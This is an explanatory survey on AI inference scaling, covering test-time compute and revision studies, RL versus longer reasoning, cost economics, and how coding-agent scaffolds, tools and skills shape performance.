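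Snell and colleagues also studied revision, in which the model reads its earlier answers and writes a new one. Prompting existing models to correct their own mistakes had been largely ineffective, so they trained PaLM 2 on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. Accuracy then rose with each round, but the model also turned about 38% of its right answers into wrong ones. They therefore used a vote or a verifier to choose among all the versions.

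Snell and colleagues found that revision alone worked best on easy questions, and a mix of revisions and fresh attempts worked best on harder ones. By choosing the method according to difficulty, they could beat best-of-N with a quarter of the computing (64 samples instead of 256). However, they estimated each question's difficulty from 2,048 samples and did not count that computing in the comparison.

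### More thinking or a larger model

Snell and colleagues are best known for comparing extra thinking with extra pretraining. Their rival was a model with about 14 times as many parameters, trained on the same amount of text. A larger model costs more to train and more to run. For the same total computing, the smaller model can use

M + 3(M − 1)/R

times as much inference compute as before, where M is the ratio of the models' sizes and R is the number of tokens generated in use divided by the number used in pretraining. The 3 appears because a token takes about three times as much computing in training as in use. If R is 0.16, a lightly used model can afford about 258 times as much thinking. If R is 22, as for a popular product, it can afford about 16 times as much.

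The smaller model with more thinking generally did better on easy and medium questions, or with light use. On the hardest fifth of questions, no method made much progress, and spending the computing on pretraining was more effective. Extra thinking helped where the base model already had a fair chance of answering correctly, which is consistent with the formula for repeated attempts. The comparison somewhat favored the smaller model because the larger one gave a single answer with no extra thinking, whereas a developer can give a larger model extra thinking too.

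In a doctoral thesis two years later, *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time*, Snell (2026) still held that computing during pretraining and computing at answer time are not one-to-one substitutes. Snell also argues that performance on the hardest reasoning tasks rises far too slowly with pretraining alone. But thinking at answer time, Snell notes, makes the user wait longer and has the model repeat the same work for related questions. One remedy Snell proposes is "sleep-time compute", in which the model works through a document before anyone asks about it, so that it can reuse the work for many later questions.

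### Teams of agents

OpenAI's guide for developers describes a team in which a primary agent splits up a task, gives the parts to subagents that work at the same time, and combines their results. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the announcement of a model released in July, gives scores for a setting called "ultra" that runs four agents by default. With this setting, the score rose from 88.8% to 91.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks; from 90.4% to 92.2% on BrowseComp, a web research test; and from 71.2% to 74.3% on SEC-Bench Pro, which asks for working demonstrations of software flaws. The team eliminated 11% to 28% of the remaining failures and finished sooner, but used more tokens.

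The largest published example is the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages that took experts months to verify. Before a computer can check a proof, someone has to rewrite every step, however trivial, in a formal language such as Lean. Mathematicians expected this to take years, but dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days in August 2026, according to Anthropic. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean and used about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 for each of the 30,300 theorems they proved along the way.

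Anthropic's first attempts failed. The agents had some early success but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The run succeeded after the company switched to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, helped build. Prove2Me keeps every theorem statement in a shared graph, with links from each theorem to the ones its proof relies on. An agent picks an open statement and tries to prove it, assuming the linked statements are true, and Lean accepts or rejects the result. Since a proof depends only on what the linked theorems state, agents can prove a theorem and the ones it relies on at the same time.

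The graph also raises the chance of success. A single attempt at the whole theorem would have had almost no chance, and with p that small, repeated attempts would have helped little. With the graph, the agents could instead work on tens of thousands of small theorems, each with a reasonable p and a reliable check, which more computing can solve. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents estimated in their shared plan that the rest of Mazur's theorem, a major component, would take one to three weeks, and they finished it that evening.

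With so many dependent steps, the checker has to be extremely reliable. If one accepted theorem in 10,000 were wrong, a proof resting on 29,511 of them would contain about three errors on average and have about a 5% chance of containing none. Lean also cannot check whether a statement is worth proving. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that agents usually checked that a statement was true before others worked on it, and caught several false ones early. On the third day one agent pointed out an error in another's planned argument about modular functions, and the second agent dropped the plan.

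Even a proof checker like Lean can accept a false proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, present in all stable versions up to 4.33.1, that let through a bogus proof short enough to fit in a screenshot. The bug casts little doubt on Claude's proof, which also passed two independent external checkers, but a system that generates millions of attempts could stumble on one like it.

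Humans occasionally set priorities during the run and wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal, but the agents had a published proof to follow. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand* reports that a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise the theorem said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result and everything about what formalisation can now do.

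### How far the gains go: the 2026 study

Most tasks lack a checker as good as Lean. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of extra computing on a wider range of tasks. The team, mostly from AISI, ran five benchmarks on three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six models used the same simple scaffold. The team added earlier AISI results, from a partly different set of models, on two cybersecurity evaluations, a set of 71 hacking exercises and a simulated 32-stage attack called The Last Ones.

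Each model attempted every task five times with feedback on whether its answers were right, and five times with only confirmation that they had been saved. The model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and compaction let the run continue past the context window. A run ended early if the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. Budgets ranged from 5 million to 100 million tokens per run. These totals count the context again at every step, so a model that takes 100 steps with 100,000 tokens in its context uses 10 million.

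McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission in a run was right, even when the model had no feedback and could not have known which one to choose. The scores therefore measure coverage, meaning how often at least one submission was right. Counting only the first or last submission lowered scores on most benchmarks.

The table shows average gains in percentage points. The third column converts gains from larger budgets to gains per tenfold increase, because the usual budgets differ widely.

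| Benchmark | Gain from raising the usual token budget to the study's limit | Same gain per tenfold increase | Gain from submitting repeatedly | Gain from ten short runs instead of one long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 11.7 (1 million to 10 million) | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 1.3 (7.3 million to 10 million) | about 9 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
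| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11.9 (64,000 to 5 million) | about 6 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.3 (16 million to 30 million) | about 1 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0.3 (16,000 to 10 million) | about 0.1 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

TerminalBench scores were still climbing steeply at the budget limit. The benchmark looks almost exhausted in the second column because evaluators already run it with large budgets. On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, although new answers to the same question still sometimes scored better. The last two columns for HealthBench count an answer as a pass if it scored above the median, so they are not on the same scale as the 0.3.

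Whether a curve flattened also depended on the model. McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as flat when a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one point at the limit. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones generally kept improving. On the hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, levelled off at a low score and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, at a high one, probably for opposite reasons.

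Newer models solved more tasks on all six evaluations that the team could break down this way, and on five they solved the tasks within their reach more consistently. They used fewer tokens per solved task on only four. Better models thus got more out of a large budget mainly by solving harder tasks. However, only twelve tasks came from FrontierMath, and newer models may have seen some of its public problems in training.

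Telling the model whether it was right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, more than 90% of the runs without feedback ended because the model kept giving the same answer. Only a few ran out of tokens, so a larger budget would not have helped the rest.

In 2024, Snell and colleagues had to train a model specially before revision worked, whereas released models now gain from it with a short prompt. Splitting a budget into ten short, separate runs tended to help newer models less on all five benchmarks, and on FrontierMath the three newest did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. This trend is suggestive at best, because it covers only six models. The gain from more computing still depends on the underlying model.

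The study used one plain scaffold and presents its gains as a lower bound on what more elaborate methods could reach. The choice of token budget also changes estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI measures the length of hacking tasks that a model completes with 80% reliability, based on how long they take skilled humans. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14 and made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper.

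Part of that jump comes from giving the model enough tokens to finish the task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates using more computing because tasks are larger from using more relative to what a human would cost for the same task. AISI finds that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in line with the time a person would need, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work. No model completed The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A lower token cap hides an ability the model already has. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown therefore wants evaluators to publish curves of performance against compute instead of single scores, and OpenAI now does so in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6.

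### When longer thinking hurts

More thinking can also make answers worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues designed tasks to show this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025). In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant mathematics or program code, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning. As its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to around 85–90% with mathematical distractions and about 80% with code. In its written reasoning, the model often reached the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant details.

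OpenAI's o3 was mostly unaffected by the distractions but did badly when the question resembled a famous paradox, apparently because the familiar wording made an easy question look hard. When several models had to predict grades from data with misleading features, longer reasoning led them to replace sensible assumptions with plausible but wrong ones. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt largely fixed this.

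Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In one setup they asked for a particular amount of thinking. In the other they let the model decide, collected five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. DeepSeek R1's accuracy on the fruit question with five distractions fell from 70% to 30% as its reasoning got longer, but only when it chose its own length. That drop does not prove that length caused the errors, because a model that has already gone wrong may write more as a result. The decline in Claude Opus 4 is stronger evidence because it appeared in both setups.

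On standard arithmetic benchmarks, the same models stayed accurate no matter how long they reasoned. The traps in the new tasks are artificial, but irrelevant material is common in real use, such as when a search tool returns loosely related documents or a user pastes in far more than the question needs.

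## How much did reasoning models gain from training, and how much from longer thinking?

Reasoning models score higher partly because of extra reinforcement learning, which a company pays for once, and partly because of their longer chains of thought, which cost money at every use. Comparing GPT-4o with o3 doesn't reveal how much each contributes, because OpenAI changed both at the same time.

### Splitting the gain

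Separating the gains from training and from longer thinking requires scores and token counts for both a reasoning model and the model it was built from. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord used Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He took the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the base model, assuming that Anthropic had built 3.7 Sonnet from it. Anthropic's loss curve, published fourteen months later, supports this assumption because the two models have nearly identical losses.

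Ord first plotted the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, using a logarithmic scale for the tokens. The points lie close to a straight line, so each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same number of points. He then placed the base model on the same chart, where it falls slightly below the line. The vertical distance up to the line is what RL adds when both models write the same amount. The rest of the gain comes from moving along the line to longer chains of thought:

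total gain = [R(T₀) − B] + [R(T₁) − R(T₀)]

B is the base model's score, T₀ is the number of tokens it used, T₁ is the number the reasoning model used when it thought longest, and R(T) is the height of the line at T tokens. The table gives Ord's results in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Gain from RL at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (the hardest problems in that set) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
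| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the reasoning chains were up to 30 times as long as the base model's. A gain of 28 points over a thirtyfold increase in length is about 19 points for each tenfold increase, so the 6 points from RL were about the gain expected from doubling the number of tokens.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier credited about half of the gain to RL. They compared the base model with the reasoning model with its thinking switched off. Even then, the reasoning model wrote about twice as much, and on Ord's line for MATH that doubling alone adds nearly 6 points. Ord counts those points as gains from longer reasoning, which is one reason he credits less of the gain to RL.

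A straight line can't fit the whole range, because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. Ord says the RL part would still be substantially smaller with any S-shaped curve he might fit instead. The bigger weakness is that his evidence covers only one reasoning model from one company and three benchmarks of short-answer questions.

The split also depends on which change is counted first. The 28 points come from moving along the reasoning model's line, and the base model has no such line. Ord says that RL taught the model to use the longer chains productively. Extra tokens would have helped less without that training. PaLM 2, for example, needed special training before revising its own answers helped. The 82% is therefore the share of the gain that requires extra tokens for every question, but longer thinking did not produce that share on its own.

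### The price of more reinforcement learning

OpenAI's announcement of o1 contained two charts of accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), worked out that compute increased by a factor of about 100 along each axis.

A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase. RL compute therefore needs about twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, so as a rule of thumb, multiplying RL compute by r raises accuracy about as much as multiplying inference compute by √r. For example, 10,000 times the RL compute gives about the same gain as 100 times the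 inference compute.

The figure of 10,000 is a round number. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase, going from 20% to 80% would take a factor of about 4,300. A chart from the launch of o3 shows accuracy on a version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL, and at that slope the factor would be about 7,400.

Ord made two further comparisons. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL for o3 as for o1, and o1 needs roughly three times as many tokens to match o3, as the rule predicts. o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on the coding benchmark SWE-bench and on GPQA Diamond. That would fit the rule if GPT-5 used ten times as much RL as o3, but OpenAI has not published how much it used, so this comparison does not really test the rule.

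RL probably scales poorly because it gives the model so little to learn from. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token it predicts. In RL on a mathematics problem, it may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of training compute as pretraining.

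Ord also compares RL with pretraining. Pretraining compute grew about a hundredfold with each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4. By two earlier estimates, matching a hundredfold increase in training takes roughly 1,000 times more inference compute. By the square-root rule, matching one such step would then take a million times more RL compute, a figure Ord calls an educated guess.

Scaling up RL nevertheless added little to total training compute at first, because developers started with so little of it. Suppose, as Ord does for illustration, that RL used 1% as much compute as pretraining for o1 and 10% as much for o3. The tenfold increase in RL then raised total training compute by only 9%. By July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that the company had used about as much compute on RL as on pretraining for its model Grok 4. From that point, ten times more RL multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 units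 to 11. Another millionfold increase would mean building a million data centres like the one that trained Grok 4, which had 200,000 chips.

Ord concluded in October 2025 that cheap RL scaling was nearly over and that having models think longer was the main kind of scaling left. He assumed that pretraining had stalled, but OpenAI's pretraining loss has since fallen quickly. His conclusion that little else remains depends on that assumption, though his RL arithmetic does not.

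### Who pays, and when

The cost of one query is

F/n + c·k

where F is the extra spending on training, n is the number of queries the model will answer, c is the cost of a query with ordinary thinking, and k is how many times longer the model thinks. Suppose a developer spends an extra $100 million on training a model that goes on to answer a billion queries. That adds $0.10 to each. If the developer instead has the model think 100 times longer on a query that costs one cent, each query costs a dollar, which is $0.99 more. With ten billion queries, the training adds only one cent to each, and the extra thinking still adds 99 cents.

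Whether more RL or longer thinking is cheaper depends on how much RL the developer has already done. Suppose pretraining cost $100 million, and ten times more RL improves the model as much as three times more thinking. Raising RL from 1% to 10% of the pretraining budget costs $9 million, or 0.9 cents per query over a billion queries. Tripling the thinking on a one-cent query costs an extra 2 cents, so the training is cheaper. Raising RL from 100% to 1,000% costs $900 million, or 90 cents per query over the same billion queries, so longer thinking is cheaper unless the model answers more than 45 billion queries.

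Longer thinking also has the advantage that developers can limit it to hard questions. If a normal query costs one cent and only one query in a hundred needs 100 times more thinking, the average cost rises by about one cent. By contrast, a developer has to pay the full cost of training before the first query arrives.

### Falling prices

The calculation treats the price of thinking as fixed, but Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the price of reaching a given level of ability drops fast. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini with high reasoning effort needed around 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 with low effort needed about 5 million in December. Each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost nearly three times as much, so the total cost fell by a factor of three in eight months, a rate of about fivefold per year.

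Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of doing a given task with AI generally falls five- to tenfold every year. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI system first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. Costs fall because chips get cheaper and engineers find ways to run the same model with less computing. Developers also train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones (distillation) and train models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

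The decline may well slow, because below some size a model is probably too small to be a capable agent no matter how its developer trains it. Distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, so the price of reaching a given benchmark score may fall faster than the price of useful ability.

The reply mostly applies to people who want last year's ability, which gets much cheaper each year. Ord's argument is about people who always want the best available results, and they keep paying for long thinking at the frontier. The price drops also come partly from better training. GPT-5.2 reached the same score as o4-mini with about a ninth of the tokens, so improvements to the model replaced thinking that o4-mini users had to pay for.

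Epoch AI also doubts the figure of 10,000. Ord read his slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on one axis, and a better training method can change the slope. Epoch's reply compares two RL methods, one of which improved more than twice as fast as the other with added compute, although at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. Doubling the RL slope on the o1 chart would be enough for a tenfold increase in RL compute to improve performance as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the training budget, and much of the later work went into extending RL beyond mathematics and coding.

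No exchange rate between RL and longer thinking can cover every task. Epoch AI agrees that longer thinking is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks that a model can already sometimes solve. But more RL also lets models do tasks that they could not do before with any amount of thinking.

### Longer thinking or larger tasks

Total spending per task has also risen because models now attempt bigger jobs. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research makes the difference precise with a curve of budget against time horizon. A budget's time horizon is the time a person would need for the longest task that a model completes in half of its attempts on that budget.

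A person's curve of task length against cost is a straight line because a task twice as long costs twice as much in wages. Greenblatt expects an AI model's curve to start out straight too, at a lower cost, and then level off as each further gain in task length costs more than the last. A more capable model's curve has slightly lower costs and stays straight for longer.

Some invented prices show the difference. Suppose a skilled worker costs $100 an hour. An older model completes one-hour tasks for $5 and four-hour tasks for $20, which is 5% of the worker's cost each time. Beyond that, its cost rises faster than the worker's, and eight-hour tasks cost $400, half of the worker's $800. A newer model completes eight-hour tasks for $40, which is twice what the older model needed for four-hour tasks but still 5% of the worker's cost. The company could repeat that kind of progress with an even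 longer task next year. Paying the older model $400 would also reach eight hours, but it raises the cost from 5% to 50% of the worker's, and the company couldn't do that many times before the worker became cheaper.

Greenblatt counts spending as inference scaling only when it rises as a fraction of the human cost. He suspects that most progress in 2025 came from models doing larger tasks at about the same fraction. He makes an exception for some of the work behind AI's gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably relied on far more inference compute relative to human cost. His charts use made-up data to illustrate the curve he expects. AISI's finding that agents' token use grows roughly in line with human working time fits the straight part of the curve.

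A commenter on the post proposed checking whether the cost of running models is doubling faster than their time horizons. If it is, AI systems are becoming more expensive per hour of human work they replace, and Ord's worry applies. The choice of models also matters. Epoch AI points out that when Ord examined costs on METR's tasks, he used only models that were the best available at their release, which leaves out how cheap the same ability became later.

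The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on MATH still count as inference scaling in Greenblatt's sense, because the questions stayed the same while the number of tokens rose thirtyfold. The model's cost started at a very low fraction of the human cost. If a competition problem takes a person six minutes at $100 an hour, the human cost is $10, and moving the model from one cent to 30 cents raises the fraction from 0.1% to 3%. Another thirtyfold increase would bring it to about 90%, and one more after that would make the model far more expensive than the person.

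### A one-time step

The square-root rule implies that RL gave developers a jump in capabilities that they can't repeat cheaply. While RL was a tiny part of the training budget, a developer could increase it tenfold several times at almost no cost. Once RL is as large as pretraining, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. If that budget triples every year, RL triples too, which is worth about 1.7 times as many tokens. On the AIME line, this would add around 7 points a year, compared with about 16 for each nearly free tenfold increase. Capabilities would then rise steeply while RL caught up, and afterwards return to roughly their earlier rate of growth from a higher level.

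*The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Ord, February 2026) extends the point to every kind of compute scaling. Each needs exponentially growing inputs to give steady gains, and that growth can't continue forever. RL is therefore unusual mainly in how soon further scaling could require large amounts of compute.

The published trend does not show the return yet. According to one analysis by Epoch AI, the top score on its capabilities index has risen at a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Another Epoch AI estimate puts the rise at 16.6 points a year. But the top score can come from any company's model, and companies did not all start training reasoning models at the same time.

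OpenAI and Anthropic each roughly doubled their rate of progress once, and nostalgebraist suspects both took the same RL step at different times. If the whole field had sped up twice, the frontier would be moving at four times its original rate, and it is not. nostalgebraist also notes that nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI agents helping to build AI, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

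METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic since October 2025 and said that AI probably drove much of the gain, though the evidence was not decisive, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't check how much of the speed-up came from RL. If it came only from RL spending catching up with pretraining, it should fade once the two budgets are comparable, but Anthropic has not published either budget.

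### Some models use extra tokens better than others

Ord's line for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ends at the longest chain that the model could use well. That limit depends on training, and the relationship may have changed recently. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research group Forethought, Tillman (2026) considers a model whose RL tasks used at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning. He argues that if this were an early reasoning model, such as o1 or DeepSeek R1, more tokens would have helped only up to about that length. Some newer models keep improving well beyond the reasoning lengths used in their training, which he calls compute extrapolation.

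Tillman uses two measures of how gains continue past the training length. The ceiling is the length at which gains stop, divided by the training length, so a model trained at 100,000 tokens that stops improving at two million has a ceiling of 20. The slope is the gain beyond the training length divided by the gain the earlier curve predicts. If the curve predicts 20 more points at a million tokens and the model gains 10, the slope is 0.5. He defines the training length as the length below which 99% of the training compute was spent, so that one enormous training task can't distort the result.

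Tillman thinks developers began to master this only in the past year, and perhaps only in fields such as mathematics and hacking, where a model can easily tell whether it is making progress. Outsiders can seldom confirm this because they don't know how much compute each training task used. AISI's FrontierMath results look at least consistent with his view, since the two oldest models levelled off early while the newer ones generally kept gaining. If Tillman is right, one round of RL can support much more thinking than the training itself contained, and gains from inference depend less on further RL than Ord's account suggests.

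A METR research note of 5 December by Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich uses a related idea to explain why improvement in OpenAI's pretraining loss sped up in early 2026 while the ECI and METR's own capability index did not. According to the Swedish news site Techkoll, in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the note proposes that models differ both in how well their base models predict text and in how effectively they use additional output tokens. Both indices let a model write as much as it needs, so an improvement in either respect can raise its score.

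A made-up example shows how this could hide an acceleration. Suppose that in one year a company's models learn to use ten times as many tokens, which adds 12 points to their score, and a slightly better base model adds 2. The next year, the models learn to use only twice as many tokens, which adds 3.6 points, but a much better base model adds 10.4. The score rises by 14 points in both years, even though pretraining contributes about five times as much in the second.

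The METR researchers offer this as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than METR's reports. According to Techkoll, METR thinks the balance between the two abilities has varied over time across OpenAI's models, which fits the flat loss and rising scores from GPT-4o to o3. A proper test would compare each model's scores at several fixed token budgets with the loss of its base model.

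## How do scaffolds and tools turn a model into an agent?

A model becomes an agent when a scaffold carries out the actions that it requests and returns the results, over and over.

### One bug fix, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other coding agents use much the same loop. The online shop's bug, in which customers who order exactly ten items miss their discount, shows how the loop works.

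The scaffold first assembles a prompt. It contains general instructions (the system prompt), a list of tools, notes on which folders the agent may change, and the programmer's request. Each entry in the tool list gives a name, a short description in English and the arguments that the tool accepts. For a shell, which runs typed commands, the arguments are the command, a working folder and a time limit. The run might then go like this:

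1. The model outputs a tool call that searches the code for "discount". The scaffold checks that the call is valid and allowed, runs the search, and adds the matching lines to the end of the prompt.
2. The scaffold sends the longer prompt to the model. The model requests the pricing file, and the scaffold returns it with numbered lines.
3. The existing tests cover only orders of nine and eleven items, so the model writes a test for an order of ten and runs it. The test fails, which confirms the complaint.
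4. The model requests an edit that replaces the faulty line, but it copies the old line with the wrong indentation. The scaffold finds no match and returns an error message.
5. The model copies the line correctly and tries again. The scaffold makes the change, runs a quick syntax check and reports no problems.
6. The model runs the full test suite. One test still fails because the checkout page has its own copy of the comparison. The model corrects the copy, and every test passes.
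7. The model writes a message to the programmer that contains no tool call. The scaffold displays it and stops.

In pseudocode, the loop is:

```
history = instructions + tool list + notes + user's request

repeat up to MAX_STEPS times:
    reply = model(history)
    history = history + reply

    if reply contains no tool call:
        return reply                  # the model has finished

    for each tool call in reply:
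        if the call is invalid or not allowed:
            result = error message
        else:
            result = output of the call, including any error
        history = history + result

    if the same call keeps repeating:
        history = history + reminder to change approach
    if history is near the context limit:
        history = compact(history)

return "stopped at the step limit"
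```

An agent normally stops when the model stops requesting tools, even if the bug isn't fixed. It can also run forever, so developers limit its steps, time or spending.

The model retains nothing between calls, so the scaffold sends the whole history each time. If the prompt starts at 5,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, the twentieth prompt has 43,000 tokens, and the model has processed 480,000 in total. Prompt caching avoids repeating some of this computation when a new prompt begins with exactly the same tokens as an old one. Codex therefore adds new material at the end of the prompt and avoids changing anything earlier. A bug once made it list some tools in an inconsistent order, which made caching less effective.

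### What each component adds

A coding agent can do most of its work through a shell, which lets it search and edit files, run tests and start other programs. The agent mini-swe-agent has no other tool, and its core is about 100 lines of code. It scores over 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of real bug reports.

Separate tools for reading, searching and editing files add little that a shell can't do, but they let the scaffold check each request. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a scaffold that refuses to edit a file if the model hasn't read it or if it has changed since the model read it. They tested the scaffold with three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and with Mistral Medium 3.5. File tools raised the scores of models that were weak at shell commands, while models that were good at shell commands worked well with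 the shell alone, at a much lower cost.

Code execution lets the model do exact arithmetic and combine many actions. A short script can go through last month's orders and list every customer who overpaid. Without the script, the model would need thousands of tokens and make some mistakes. Web search supplies facts too recent or too obscure for the model to have learned in training. Fan and colleagues left web search out of their tests because SWE-bench's bug reports are public, and a search could have found the published fix.

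Böckeler (2026), in *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, divides the controls around a coding agent into guides, which steer it before it acts, and sensors, which check the result afterwards. Tests are sensors that run in milliseconds to seconds and give reliable results, whereas a review by another model is slower, more expensive and less consistent. An agent with only guides gets no feedback on whether the rules worked, while one with only sensors keeps repeating the same mistakes.

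*The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks* (2026) compares the two kinds of control on a different task, extracting the rules on who may join a trial from 40 clinical trial protocols. The base agent, running on Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.4% on a measure that penalises both missing and invented rules. Written guides to the task alone raised the score to 68.0%, and a loop that checked the output alone raised it to 73.1%. Using both raised it to 79.9%, a gain of 14.5 points, compared with 10.3 for the separate gains added together.

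Such written guides are called skills. A skill file for the shop might explain how to start a test copy of the payment system. The scaffold usually shows the model only a list of skills and loads the full text of one when the model requests it. *EngineAgent* (2026) tests skills in an agent that modifies the software for running language models on small devices. The full agent completed 9 of 12 tasks. Without skills for building and debugging on the hardware, it completed 5, and its build and debugging failures rose from 11 to 83. Without an index of how the layers of the code fit together, it completed 3 and took an average of 271 turns to explore the code instead of 42. Twelve tasks is a small sample, but the increases in failures and turns are large.

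Skills can also make an agent fail at tasks it could do before. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a comparison by Tank and Nama of nearly 6,000 runs on office tasks, with and without skills. The best skills outperformed the others mainly because they caused fewer new failures, which a single average score would not show.

A planning tool stores a list of steps that the model can update, and the scaffold includes the current list in the model's input at every turn. In Fan and colleagues' tests, the tool kept weaker models going long enough to attempt an edit, so they solved more tasks at a higher cost. Stronger models solved about as many tasks as before, but more cheaply, because planning cut out repeated checks after the edit.

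Error handling keeps one failed action from ending the run. Fan and colleagues' scaffold returns every error to the model as text. If the model makes too many identical calls in a row, the scaffold adds a one-time reminder to the context. Without such a check, an agent can repeat a failing command until it reaches its step limit.

### Why the interface matters more than the number of tools

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues tested in *SWE-agent* (2024) whether models need different software interfaces from people. With only a Linux shell, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11.0% of 300 bug reports from SWE-bench Lite. SWE-agent kept the shell and added a few simple commands for viewing, searching and editing files. With these, the same model solved 18.0%, and the cost per solved task rose from $1.46 to $1.67.

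Yang and colleagues then changed one part of the interface at a time:

| Part of the interface | SWE-agent's version (18.0% solved) | Alternative | Solved with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Short list of all matches | No search command | 15.7% |
| Search | Short list of all matches | Matches shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| Editing | Replaces a range of lines and rejects syntax errors | No check for errors | 15.0% |
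| Editing | Replaces a range of lines and rejects syntax errors | No edit command | 10.3% |
| File viewer | 100 lines at a time | 30 lines at a time | 14.3% |
| File viewer | 100 lines at a time | Whole file | 12.7% |

The results for the search tools show that adding a tool can lower the score. One tool shows matches one at a time, as a text editor does. People skip most of the matches, but GPT-4 Turbo tended to open every one, which could use up its budget or its context window. SWE-agent's command shows at most 50 matches and, if there are more, suggests a narrower search.

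The check on edits helped because mistakes led to further mistakes. In 51.7% of SWE-agent's runs on the full benchmark, at least one edit failed. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure the chance fell to 57.2%.

Newer models can also get the format of an edit wrong. In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (2026), the security researcher Can Bölük, writing as _can1357, tested 16 models on 180 small bugs planted in the code of React, a web programming library, and changed only the editing tool. One version required a patch in the strict format that OpenAI's Codex uses. Another required the model to reproduce the old text exactly, as Claude Code does. The third labelled every line with a short code, so the model could name the lines to replace without copying them.

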